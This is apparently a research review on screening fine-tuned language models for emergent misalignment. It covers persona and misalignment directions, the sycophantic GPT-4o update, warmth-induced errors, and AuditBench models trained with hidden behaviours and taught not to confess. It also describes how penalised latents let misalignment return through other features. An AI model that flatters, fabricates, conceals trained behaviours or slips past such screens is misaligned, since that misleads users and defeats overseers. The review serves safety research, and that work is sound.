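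The separation is weaker in more realistic tests. On a set of common misconceptions, the unsteered model agreed with users' false claims in 49.8% of its outputs. Steering toward sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other. In conversations where a user keeps pressing a false assumption, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. But the two had similar effects on how many times the model changed its position, with increases of 0.14 and 0.10. Neither affected praise, although these conversations weren't designed to elicit any.

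Other researchers have successfully steered "sycophancy" as a single trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that if the examples mix agreement with praise, the difference of averages overlaps with the directions for both, so steering along it changes both. This blending is a problem for screening, because a fine-tune that makes a model more likely to agree but less likely to praise could leave the blended reading almost unchanged.

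Sycophancy may need dividing into more than two parts. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for it: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image, the model shifts toward it, and the shift makes the answer less truthful, less independent or less complete. Warmth and politeness don't qualify by themselves. The four forms it lists are endorsing a claim outright, building on a false premise without questioning it, giving misleading reassurance, and changing position under pressure. A test that counts agreement with false statements covers outright endorsement and may miss much of the rest. Li and colleagues have tried their scheme on only 48 items so far, but it suggests that a panel result of "no change" on sycophancy could be weak evidence that a model hasn't become more sycophantic.

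Vennemeyer and colleagues show that researchers can change these three behaviours separately, but not that fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning might still shift a model along several distinct directions at once, and a single measurement would then work well enough. Whether it does needs to be tested on real training runs. Vennemeyer and colleagues also did not compare any of the three behaviours with evil or general misalignment, and they leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to deception.

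### A GPT-4o update that passed its tests

The most prominent such run produced OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model had become far too eager to please. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

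OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and these "generally looked good". The evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. In a trial on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on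 the evaluation and trial results and released it.

No test in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the process. Afterwards it said it would add sycophancy evaluations and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release.

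This is good evidence that a developer needs to test for sycophancy, because it rose sharply in a production model without OpenAI's tests detecting it. It does not show that a general misalignment score would have missed the change, because OpenAI's account gives no such score for the update and no measurement of anything like latent 10. OpenAI reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and a judge that looks for harmful advice might have marked some of those answers down.

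The episode is also a problem for the panel approach, because OpenAI was already running many separate tests and none of them covered the trait that went wrong. A panel detects only the traits its designers thought to include. The people who noticed something wrong were talking to the model without any particular trait in mind.

### Training for warmth

A controlled experiment comes closer to showing a trait shift in an otherwise well-behaved model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters to sound friendlier. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the same content. According to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic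 makes them less reliable*, the set contained 3,667 pairs of messages. It included no bad advice, and many companies would willingly train on similar data.

The warm models made more mistakes than the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions, on which the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for model and task. These averages are a safer guide to the typical effect than the abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points.

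Agreement with false beliefs rose even more. When the user added a wrong belief to the question ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. The gap also depended on the user's mood. It was 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness and 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

So warmth training worsened at least two of the traits that a panel would test. The warm models agreed more often with false beliefs, which is sycophancy by any of the definitions above. They were also less accurate on plain questions, where the user had offered no view to defer to. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would have found part of the damage and might have attributed all of it to a tendency to agree.

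The controls make this study persuasive. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't cause the problem by itself. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points. The smallest warm model lost 8.6 points on one standard test of knowledge and mathematics, but scores on these tests otherwise hardly changed, so a routine check for lost capabilities would have passed most of the warm models.

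Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure general misalignment in any of their four follow-up analyses, so it is unknown whether a general screen would also have passed the warm models. They did ask the models for help with harmful requests from a set called AdvBench, and the warm models refused about as often as the originals. That is reassuring, but refusal is a different property from general misalignment. Betley and colleagues' models that complied with harmful requests still gave largely normal answers to ordinary questions, and a model could also refuse to explain bomb-making but give malicious advice about a marriage. The experiment shows that harmless-looking data can cause sycophancy and factual errors without weakening refusals.

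That test would be fairly simple. The cold fine-tune of GPT-4o is close to a matched benign control, and Wang and colleagues found latent 10 in GPT-4o. If the warm version gave no misaligned answers and latent 10 was no more active in it than in the cold version, the panel's supporters would have the clear example they need. Higher activation in the warm version would be evidence that the axis covers more than malice. Only OpenAI could measure latent 10, because outsiders can fine-tune GPT-4o but cannot see its activations.

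### Hallucination from learning new facts

Companies often fine-tune a model to teach it facts about their products or procedures, and this too can make it less truthful. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this with closed-book question answering, where a model must answer from memory, by varying the share of training examples whose facts were new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched what it already knew. Once it had learned them, its tendency to hallucinate about other things rose in proportion.

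One proposed explanation is that training rewards the model for stating facts it has no basis for, so it learns to do the same elsewhere. Something similar may be happening, since related work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes most of the damage to interference between related facts. A model stores these facts in overlapping internal representations, so learning a new one can corrupt the others, and the forgetting grows with the overlap. On this account, fine-tuning a model on the specifications of a firm's new pumps would be more likely to corrupt its knowledge of other pumps than its knowledge of poetry.

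If interference is the main cause, there is no reason to expect a villainous persona to become more active, because the training answers are true and the model's errors come from damaged information. This is the strongest theoretical reason to doubt that one axis could cover everything, since interference would produce a serious fault without involving the model's character.

The "hallucination" entry in an internal panel may detect deliberate fabrication but miss factual mistakes. Researchers usually extract the hallucination direction by instructing a model to fabricate. A model that has lost a fact and gives a wrong one by mistake may not move along that direction, even though users see the same kind of error. Testing the fine-tuned model on factual questions that the original model answers correctly would check for these mistakes more directly.

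A correct diagnosis also helps in choosing a repair. The brief retraining that Wang and colleagues used against misalignment addresses a persona. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* recommends countering forgetting by keeping the model's output probabilities close to their earlier values during training or, where the model doesn't need to learn new facts, by freezing some of its parameters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that adding a small number of already known facts late in training also helps.

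The 2024 experiments predate the first report of emergent misalignment by nine months, and like the later papers, they studied factual recall rather than general misalignment. These studies show how factual errors can rise after harmless training. Given the mechanism, a model with such errors would probably still pass a screen for general misalignment, but this is an inference.

### Invented facts in AuditBench models

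In the last example, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained faults into 56 models to test auditing methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictional model called PRISM-4, in some cases by fine-tuning it on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4's behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess.

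The team later checked three of these models for side effects. The intended behaviours were optimism, pep and self-promotion, none of which requires making things up. The models kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, but they sometimes invented facts they had no source for, such as the exact number of parameters in PRISM-4. They also went off topic and occasionally produced inappropriate content, including a sexual term in an unrelated answer. Sheshadri and colleagues consider this normal for narrow fine-tuning on a model of this size.

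This evidence for the panel is suggestive at best. The team doesn't give a rate for the invented facts, and their side-effect checks covered only three models, which they compared with the original Llama rather than a matched benign control. Their example is also a special case, since a model trained to play a fictional system has to improvise when someone asks about that system's size. The checks did not include a general misalignment score, so it is unknown whether the models would have passed on that measure.

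*AuditBench* also measured how often an AI investigator identified a model's hidden behaviour when given different tools. One tool was Petri, an automated auditor whose standard scenarios mostly offer the model chances to commit serious sabotage. Petri ran these scenarios and kept the 50 conversations that it rated most concerning or bizarre. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it could only chat with the model. It identified a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 when it could only chat. Searching for generally alarming behaviour therefore made some hidden behaviours easier to identify than plain conversation did, and others harder.

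In the same project, Sheshadri and colleagues also found a fault that neither a misalignment axis nor a typical panel would cover. In some conversations, a model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. They found this by having a grader model read 11,060 transcripts and report anything unintended, so nobody had to name the fault in advance. The cause was a bug that, in an average of 11.2% of training pairs, had put users' messages where the model's answers belonged. The worst model showed the fault in 66.3% of responses to a targeted test, and correcting the data reduced that to 0.6%.

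Wang and colleagues, by contrast, measured both general misalignment and separate harms. Their reward-hacking GPT-4o is evidence against relying on a single behavioural score, but not against using an internal axis, because latent 10 was more active in that model.

### One cause for several faults

A supporter of the single axis could reply that these faults come from one source and look separate only because researchers describe them at the surface. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea a mathematical form. It derives sycophancy, hallucination and deception from model misspecification, which means that an AI system chooses its actions using a picture of the world that cannot be made to fit reality.

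Their framework comes from theoretical economics. An agent chooses actions, and the world returns feedback on each action a with true probabilities Q(·|a). The agent doesn't know Q. It has a family of possible world models Q_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, and none of them matches Q. From the feedback on its own actions, the agent settles on the least bad fit:

θ\* = the θ that minimises Σₐ π(a) · D(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a))

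Here π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The agent then takes whichever action looks best under θ\*. Since π appears in the formula, the agent's beliefs and actions depend on each other. An action that produces the beliefs that justify it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and an agent can keep taking it indefinitely.

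An assistant with a wrong model of its raters can keep flattering them even when candour would earn more approval. Suppose that raters approve 70% of its flattering answers and 80% of its candid ones, but in its world model the two rates always add up to 100%. If it always flatters, it gets 70% approval and concludes that candour would earn only 30%, so it goes on flattering and never collects the data that would correct it. An assistant that started out candid would get 80% approval, conclude that flattery would earn only 20%, and stay candid.

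The same arithmetic applies to hallucination. With the same numbers, an assistant choosing between confidently inventing an answer and admitting ignorance gets stuck inventing answers. Xu and colleagues describe the two problems as conceptually isomorphic, meaning they share a structure and differ only in what the actions stand for. They report that behavioural experiments on six model families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, match their predictions of when unsafe behaviour becomes stable.

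The theory fits the GPT-4o update fairly well, because thumbs-up ratings reward approval, and a model that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy will learn to seek approval. It fits the new-facts experiments less well. The damage there comes from storing true statements, with no rater involved, so hallucination evidently has more than one cause. The theory itself only partly unifies these traits, since Xu and colleagues derive strategic deception from a different mistaken belief, about risk, and test it in a separate experiment.

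Even if the theory were right about every case, one internal direction might not track all the faults. The theory predicts which behaviours a learner will settle into, given its feedback and assumptions, but not how a network represents them. Smoking causes both lung disease and heart disease, yet a clear chest X-ray doesn't rule out heart disease. Similarly, one flawed reward could teach a model both to flatter and to fabricate, with each habit stored along its own direction.

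A shared cause makes the faults more likely to rise together, which would help a single axis, but the axis can fail on fine-tunes where they don't. Suppose two traits have directions at right angles, and the axis points halfway between them. If a fine-tune moves the model by 2 along each direction, the reading on the axis is (2 + 2)/√2, or about 2.83, which is a strong signal. If only one trait rises by 2, the reading is about 1.41, which could fall below a threshold set on models where both traits rose. If one trait rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, the reading is zero, although separate readings for each trait would show both changes.

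Several traits can also depend on the same components inside a model while having different directions. In each of two open models, Izawa and colleagues traced persona directions largely to three attention heads in a single layer. Attention heads are small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The same three heads contributed strongly to all six personas in the study. Each head adds a whole vector to the model's activations, so it can push in one direction for evil and in another for sycophancy. The six personas also included humorous and passionate ones, so unusual activity in these heads might reveal a change of persona without showing whether the new persona is harmful.

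## Whether the same axis appears in every fine-tune and every model

A developer who screens with one axis finds the direction in a few plainly misaligned models, then measures every new fine-tune along it. This works only if the next misaligned fine-tune shifts in the same direction. That fine-tune may differ from the earlier ones in its dataset, training method or starting model, and the direction may still detect misalignment after one of these changes but not after the others.

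### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

The evidence is strongest for datasets of bad advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) described the best-known test in their paper *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* and in a post on the Alignment Forum. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on bad medical advice, after which 18.8% of its answers to the Betley questions were misaligned. They then computed a direction for each of the model's 48 layers by taking the difference between its average activations for misaligned and aligned answers.

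Adding a layer's direction to the original chat model produced misaligned answers up to 50% of the time, with the strongest effects in the middle layers. In another medical fine-tune, with only nine very small LoRA adapters, removing a single direction cut misalignment from 11.25% to 1%.

The important test for screening used two models that differed in both topic and number of adapters. The direction tested came from the nine-adapter medical model, and removing it from a model trained on extreme-sports advice with 336 larger adapters reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%.

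The team also computed narrower directions from misaligned answers about gender, medicine and finance. These had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction, and steering with the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist. Soligo and Turner suspect that each narrow direction combines a general misalignment direction with a direction for the topic. If so, a general axis would respond to all of them but not distinguish between them.

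Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice and ranked 368 attention heads in each model by how far each head moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing each model's top five heads with the same heads from the original model reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% (medical), from 50.7% to 12.5% (financial) and from 41.7% to 11.1% (sports). Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect.

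Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written, so the agreement between the rankings is a little less impressive. The replacement test avoids this problem because each model wrote its own answers, but it used only nine prompts.

### A misaligned adapter that points elsewhere

Soligo and Turner also found a complication. LoRA works by adding the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. In the smallest version, rank 1, each matrix is a single vector, and for an input x the adapter adds

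(a · x) b

to the layer's output. The text affects only the strength of the push, which is always along b. One such adapter is enough to make Qwen2.5-14B broadly misaligned, so b is a misalignment direction that training itself has chosen. Its cosine similarity with the difference-of-averages direction in the same layer is only 0.04. Random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.014, so 0.04 is close to a right angle.

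One explanation is that both vectors contain the same misalignment direction along with a lot of unrelated material. If each has length 1 and a component of 0.2 along the shared direction, and their remaining parts are orthogonal, their cosine is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The team tested this by removing the difference-of-averages direction from b, which reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing it from the model's activations at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%. So b contains some of the shared direction but also causes misalignment in another way.

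The other explanation is that later layers turn different vectors into similar changes. When the team steered with each vector separately, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in later layers reached 0.42, well above the level for random vectors. The choice of layer could therefore decide whether a screen works, because a reading at the adapter's own layer might show almost nothing while one some layers later might show a clear shift.

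### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Different datasets might converge on one direction because the model already has it before fine-tuning. Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), also using Qwen2.5-14B. He had the original model generate an answer under a neutral prompt, then process that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker.

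Nadaf did this in four domains, including medical advice and code, and kept the four directions in which the differences were largest in each, which together span a subspace. He measured the overlap between domains' subspaces as an average of squared cosines, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. The average overlap was 0.513, far above the 0.00078 for random subspaces of the same size, but the subspaces aren't identical. About 82% of what they share lies outside a comparable subspace for writing style.

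To test whether fine-tuning depends on this structure, Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activations throughout training on bad data. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. He also added the subspace to the original model, before any training on bad data. As he added more of it, misalignment rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

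These are strong results, since Nadaf fixed the subspace before any misaligned model entered the experiment. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in the training data, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Part of this follows from the scoring, because the narrow score and the misalignment rate both use the same judge's alignment ratings. Even so, Nadaf cannot tell whether the removal eliminated a misalignment structure or the model's ability to portray any kind of bad character.

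Nadaf also compared three published fine-tunes of this model, on medical, financial and sports advice. They scored 0.90 on an index of how far their activations had shifted in a common direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. This agrees with the transfer result of Soligo and Turner, although it comes from the same starting model and family of datasets. Nadaf worked alone and on one model, and no other team has yet repeated the full set of experiments.

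### Code and profanity

The results differ when the datasets are less alike. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted misalignment directions from fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter models and compared them across all layers. One of their datasets teaches unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it also causes some broad misalignment. They rewrote this dataset and the medical one as coding tasks with the same content. For example, the question about music became a request for a function that returns the model's favourite kind.

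| Starting model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

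Datasets in a conversational format produce similar directions even when their topics are unrelated. Changing the format of the medical data lowers the similarity to 0.46, and insecure code gives a direction almost at a right angle to the one for medical advice. Much of the earlier agreement between medical, financial and sports advice may therefore come from their shared question-and-answer format.

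An ablation test supports this. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model increased it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues conclude that a direction common to all settings may not exist, and that researchers should study emergent misalignment in relation to its training data.

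Behavioural results also suggest that the task matters more than the domain. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compares misalignment across domains and tasks such as tutoring and critique. A model trained to tutor badly in one domain remained strongly misaligned as a tutor in others, but misalignment dropped sharply when the task changed, even between similar domains.

Nadaf found that code fits well into his shared subspace, which seems to contradict the results of Li and colleagues. But he obtained that subspace by telling the original model that the writer of some code was reckless, while Li and colleagues measured fine-tuned models. A model could represent reckless programmers and reckless doctors in a similar way and still change in different ways when trained on their work. Nadaf's comparison of fine-tuned models covered only the three advice datasets, so it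 doesn't show whether training on code has the same effect as training on bad advice. In GPT-4o, at least, the toxic persona latent rose after training on either one.

Hunter makes the most extreme claim of separation, in a draft on the forum LessWrong. The draft compares six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B from three research groups. The directions for two independent medical models had a cosine similarity of 0.853, and those for the financial and sports models had a similarity of 0.746. Hunter's own two models, one trained on helpful answers full of profanity and one on malicious answers, had a similarity of 0.412. Similarities between these three clusters were near zero or negative, including −0.235 between medical advice and profanity.

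Steering transferred unevenly between laboratories. Hunter's directions were 57–64% effective on the advice models built by Turner's group, but that group's directions were 12–15% effective on Hunter's models. Hunter counts anything above 50% as substantial transfer. A screener might therefore find that an axis built from one laboratory's models is useful on another's, but that an axis built from the second laboratory's models fails on the first's.

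We can't attribute the asymmetry to the laboratories alone, because they also used different data. Hunter's models learned a hostile style on a wide range of topics, while the others each learned bad advice in one field. The best layer also varied between models, and comparing directions from different layers can make them look less similar than they are. The draft is also inconsistent, describing a dominant shared component in its introduction but rejecting a shared core in its results.

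Hunter's directions steered the advice models quite well even though they were nearly orthogonal to those models' own directions, so low cosine similarity alone doesn't prove that two fine-tunes work in unrelated ways. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) provide better evidence in *BLOCK-EM*, using the same version of Llama. They found a small set of SAE latents that control misalignment in a model trained on bad financial advice. Then they fine-tuned new models on bad data from six domains, penalizing training whenever it moved those latents in the harmful direction. On average, this reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by about 4%, so the latents found with one dataset also mattered in the others. The datasets include vulnerable code as well as several kinds of advice, but an average can hide a weak result in one domain.

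### Changes in the training method

Fewer experiments vary the method while keeping the model and data fixed. A direction transferred from nine small adapters to 336 larger ones, so it can persist despite a large change in the scale of LoRA training. The rank-1 result shows that a direction can also be hard to recognise after such a change.

For reinforcement learning, the evidence is mostly behavioural. Wang and colleagues used it to produce broad misalignment in o3-mini, but they found and measured their misalignment latent in GPT-4o. The "bad boy" persona in o3-mini's chains of thought suggests a similar mechanism, though it doesn't show that the two models' activations shifted along corresponding directions.

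Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied Qwen2.5 under another form of fine-tuning. According to Nadaf, removing a persona direction during training reduced misalignment at both model sizes they tested, as it did in his own work with LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt also found that the training method and how much of the model it can change affect whether emergent misalignment appears.

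Instead of removing the persona direction, Drake and Eberstadt tried steering away from it while fine-tuning all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Misalignment unexpectedly rose from 24% to 51%, while steering along a random vector lowered it. According to them, the steering pushed the model's position on the axis below its normal level, and training compensated by pushing it back up. They ran only one random seed per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

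Even if every fine-tuning method moved a model along the same direction, some might move it further than others. A threshold set for one method would then not work for another, as Nghiem and colleagues found when they switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

### From one starting model to another

A direction from one model has no direct meaning in another. The models' activation vectors may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the same entry to represent the same thing in both. A claim that different models share an axis could mean that the same procedure finds a similar kind of feature in each, or that a direction from one model can be translated for use in another. Researchers have good evidence only that the procedure works in several models.

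In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's SAE method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which produced misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35%. They compared each fine-tuned model with a control trained on harmless data from the same field.

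In all four models, harmful training amplified features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It suppressed features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. This closely matches the pattern in GPT-4o.

But the categories are broad, and most of the 200 features that changed most in each model had no obvious link to alignment. The researchers sorted the features by hand and prioritized the kinds that earlier studies had found, which makes agreement with those studies more likely. A steering test gives firmer support, because about 20% of the selected features could make a well-behaved model misaligned, while randomly chosen features from the same top 200 almost never did.

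Features in the same category also have different strengths and effects. One jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 raised misalignment to 62%, far more than any single feature in the other three models. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of answer to the same prompt, including dreams of being worshipped by the whole world and strict rules about gender. A developer who moves from Gemma to Qwen can reuse the method but has to search for the features again.

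Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried to avoid a new search by translating directions between models. He fine-tuned four small models from different families on the same insecure code, then counted how many of their replies to 115 non-coding questions contained code or described insecure programming. This measure detects a habit left by the training, but it does not detect malice.

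Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 replies. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depended on the particular direction. Syed then ran the same prompts through each pair of models to learn a linear map between them, and used the map to convert one model's direction for use in the other. Six of the twelve converted directions reduced the count, by 13 to 46 replies. But random directions or directions at right angles worked about as well, so the converted directions probably disturbed the target model in a general way without transferring anything specific to misalignment.

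These models had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and a more flexible map might do better in larger ones. For now, a developer has good reason to extract a new axis from each starting model. This can be done without building misaligned versions of the model. Nadaf obtained his subspace from the original model using only prompts.

### When ablating the "evil" vector makes a model worse

In *Intrinsic Guardrails* (ICML 2026), Aneja, Mittal and colleagues also extracted directions from a model before harmful training, including the evil persona vector and others based on personality questionnaires. The arrangement of these directions stayed much the same after the model became misaligned, and the original vectors could still control misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This supports extracting a direction once and reusing it unchanged to measure fine-tuned versions of the model.

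Aneja and colleagues found that ablating the evil vector raised misalignment to above 40%, while amplifying it reduced misalignment to less than 3%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the vector simply measured how evil a model is. They describe the vector as an intrinsic guardrail that keeps the model's behaviour in check.

This can still fit the simple reading, because ablation sets a model's position on an axis to zero, and zero may not mean "no evil". Suppose the original model is at −3 on the evil axis and a misaligned fine-tune is at −1. Ablation moves the fine-tune to 0, further towards evil. If amplifying means doubling its position, it moves the fine-tune to −2, closer to the original. Both effects match what Aneja and colleagues report, even though higher numbers still mean more evil. The same arithmetic could explain why removing the insecure-code direction made Olmo's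 medical model worse.

The simple reading fails if amplifying means adding the evil vector. In that case, the model may need the direction to recognise cruelty and so avoid it. To distinguish these explanations, someone could set the fine-tune's position to −3, the original model's average, instead of zero. If the position measures evil, misalignment should then fall.

The answer would affect how to interpret the vector when screening. Drift is the change in position from before to after fine-tuning, so it doesn't depend on where zero is. In the example, the fine-tune has drifted by +2 towards evil, and the screen correctly flags it. But if the direction also represents recognizing harm, a harmless fine-tune that teaches a model to moderate abusive messages could raise the reading too.

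### Controlling misalignment and detecting it

Most of the evidence for a shared axis comes from steering and ablation, but a screen works only if fine-tuning itself leaves dangerous and safe models at different positions on that axis. A direction can strongly affect behaviour and still be a poor detector if dangerous fine-tunes seldom move along it, or if harmless ones move just as far.

A direction that causes misalignment can be a worse screen than one that doesn't. In an invented example, drift along direction A averages 2 in dangerous fine-tunes and 0 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. If the values follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 0.76. Along direction B, the averages are 1 and 0, but the standard deviation is only 0.25, so the AUROC is above 0.99. Even if steering showed that A causes misalignment and B has no effect on it, B would be the much better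 screen. B could be a direction for an unusual habit that models happen to pick up from the bad training data, such as putting code into ordinary conversation. It would then work only as long as bad datasets kept producing that habit.

In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent both rose after harmful training and produced misalignment when steered. But in the four models Vetter and colleagues studied, among the features that rose most after harmful training, the size of the rise did not correlate with how much misalignment steering could produce. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to repair the misaligned models across all three domains. Similarly, Nadaf prevented misalignment entirely by keeping his subspace out during training, but removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other parts of the model may produce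 the rest.

Direct tests of whether a misalignment direction predicts behavior have given mixed results. Li and colleagues paraphrased the eight Betley questions or added random tokens to them, then checked whether a model's reading on its misalignment direction predicted how evil its answers would be. Across six combinations of model and type of change, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted for prediction did better, at 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it required scores for the misaligned model's own answers, which a screener doesn't have in advance. The experiment compared wordings within one model, so a direction that predicts poorly here might still separate one model from another.

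Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether models' internal changes during training coincided with changes in behaviour. They tracked the cosine similarity between successive versions of the LoRA adapters and found no reliable match with the points at which misalignment appeared or disappeared. Nadaf objects that they had no random baseline. The adapter measure also covers every change to the adapter, including the many unrelated to misalignment, so the result is weak evidence about a direction chosen specifically to track misalignment.

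Training against an axis can also make it unreliable for detecting misalignment. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned for much longer with their penalty on the latents in place, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. A screen that checked only the penalised latents could pass such a model. Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty pushing misalignment into other features or layers, so the risk is greatest for developers who use the same latents both to prevent misalignment and to check for it.

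## How many separate things change when a fine-tune goes wrong

Two bad fine-tunes that move a model along the same internal direction may still leave it with different faults. One way to test this is to measure several kinds of harm in many fine-tuned models and see whether they rise together. The most direct evidence comes from EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built at ETH Zürich, which can be used to support either a single axis or a wide panel.

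### Eight behaviours before and after fine-tuning

EMERGE has 3,202 test items from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each of its eight behaviours. The deception items tell the model a fact and then pressure it to deny that fact. The discrimination items describe two people and ask a question about them without giving the information needed to answer it, which invites a stereotyped guess. The anti-human items ask the model whether it agrees with statements, for example that AI needs no human monitoring.

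Each behaviour has its own scoring instructions. For dangerous content, abusive content, anti-human sentiment and help with weapons of mass destruction, a refusal counts as good behaviour. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, the judge compares the answer with a reference, and refusals are not counted because there is nothing to compare. Two judge models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1 mini, score every answer using the Betley protocol's cut-offs for coherence and misalignment.

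The team fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on each of thirteen datasets. One dataset is insecure code, and six are Wang and colleagues' sets of obviously wrong advice on cars, careers, education, finance, law and science. The other six, from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors, train models in evil, sycophancy, hallucination, bad medicine, bad maths and objectionable political opinions. All 104 fine-tunes used LoRA and one pass through the data. Each model then answered every item ten times, which makes a full run expensive, at up to 32,000 answers per model.

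Giving more bad medical advice isn't emergent misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice. The team therefore labelled every item by subject and removed those that matched the training data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no requests to write malware. They also removed sycophancy items for models trained on sycophancy, and hallucination items for models trained on hallucination. If fewer than 100 items remained for a behaviour, they dropped that behaviour for that dataset.

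The benchmark reports changes, because some models behaved badly on some items before any fine-tuning. With r for the share of answers that show a behaviour, the shift is

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

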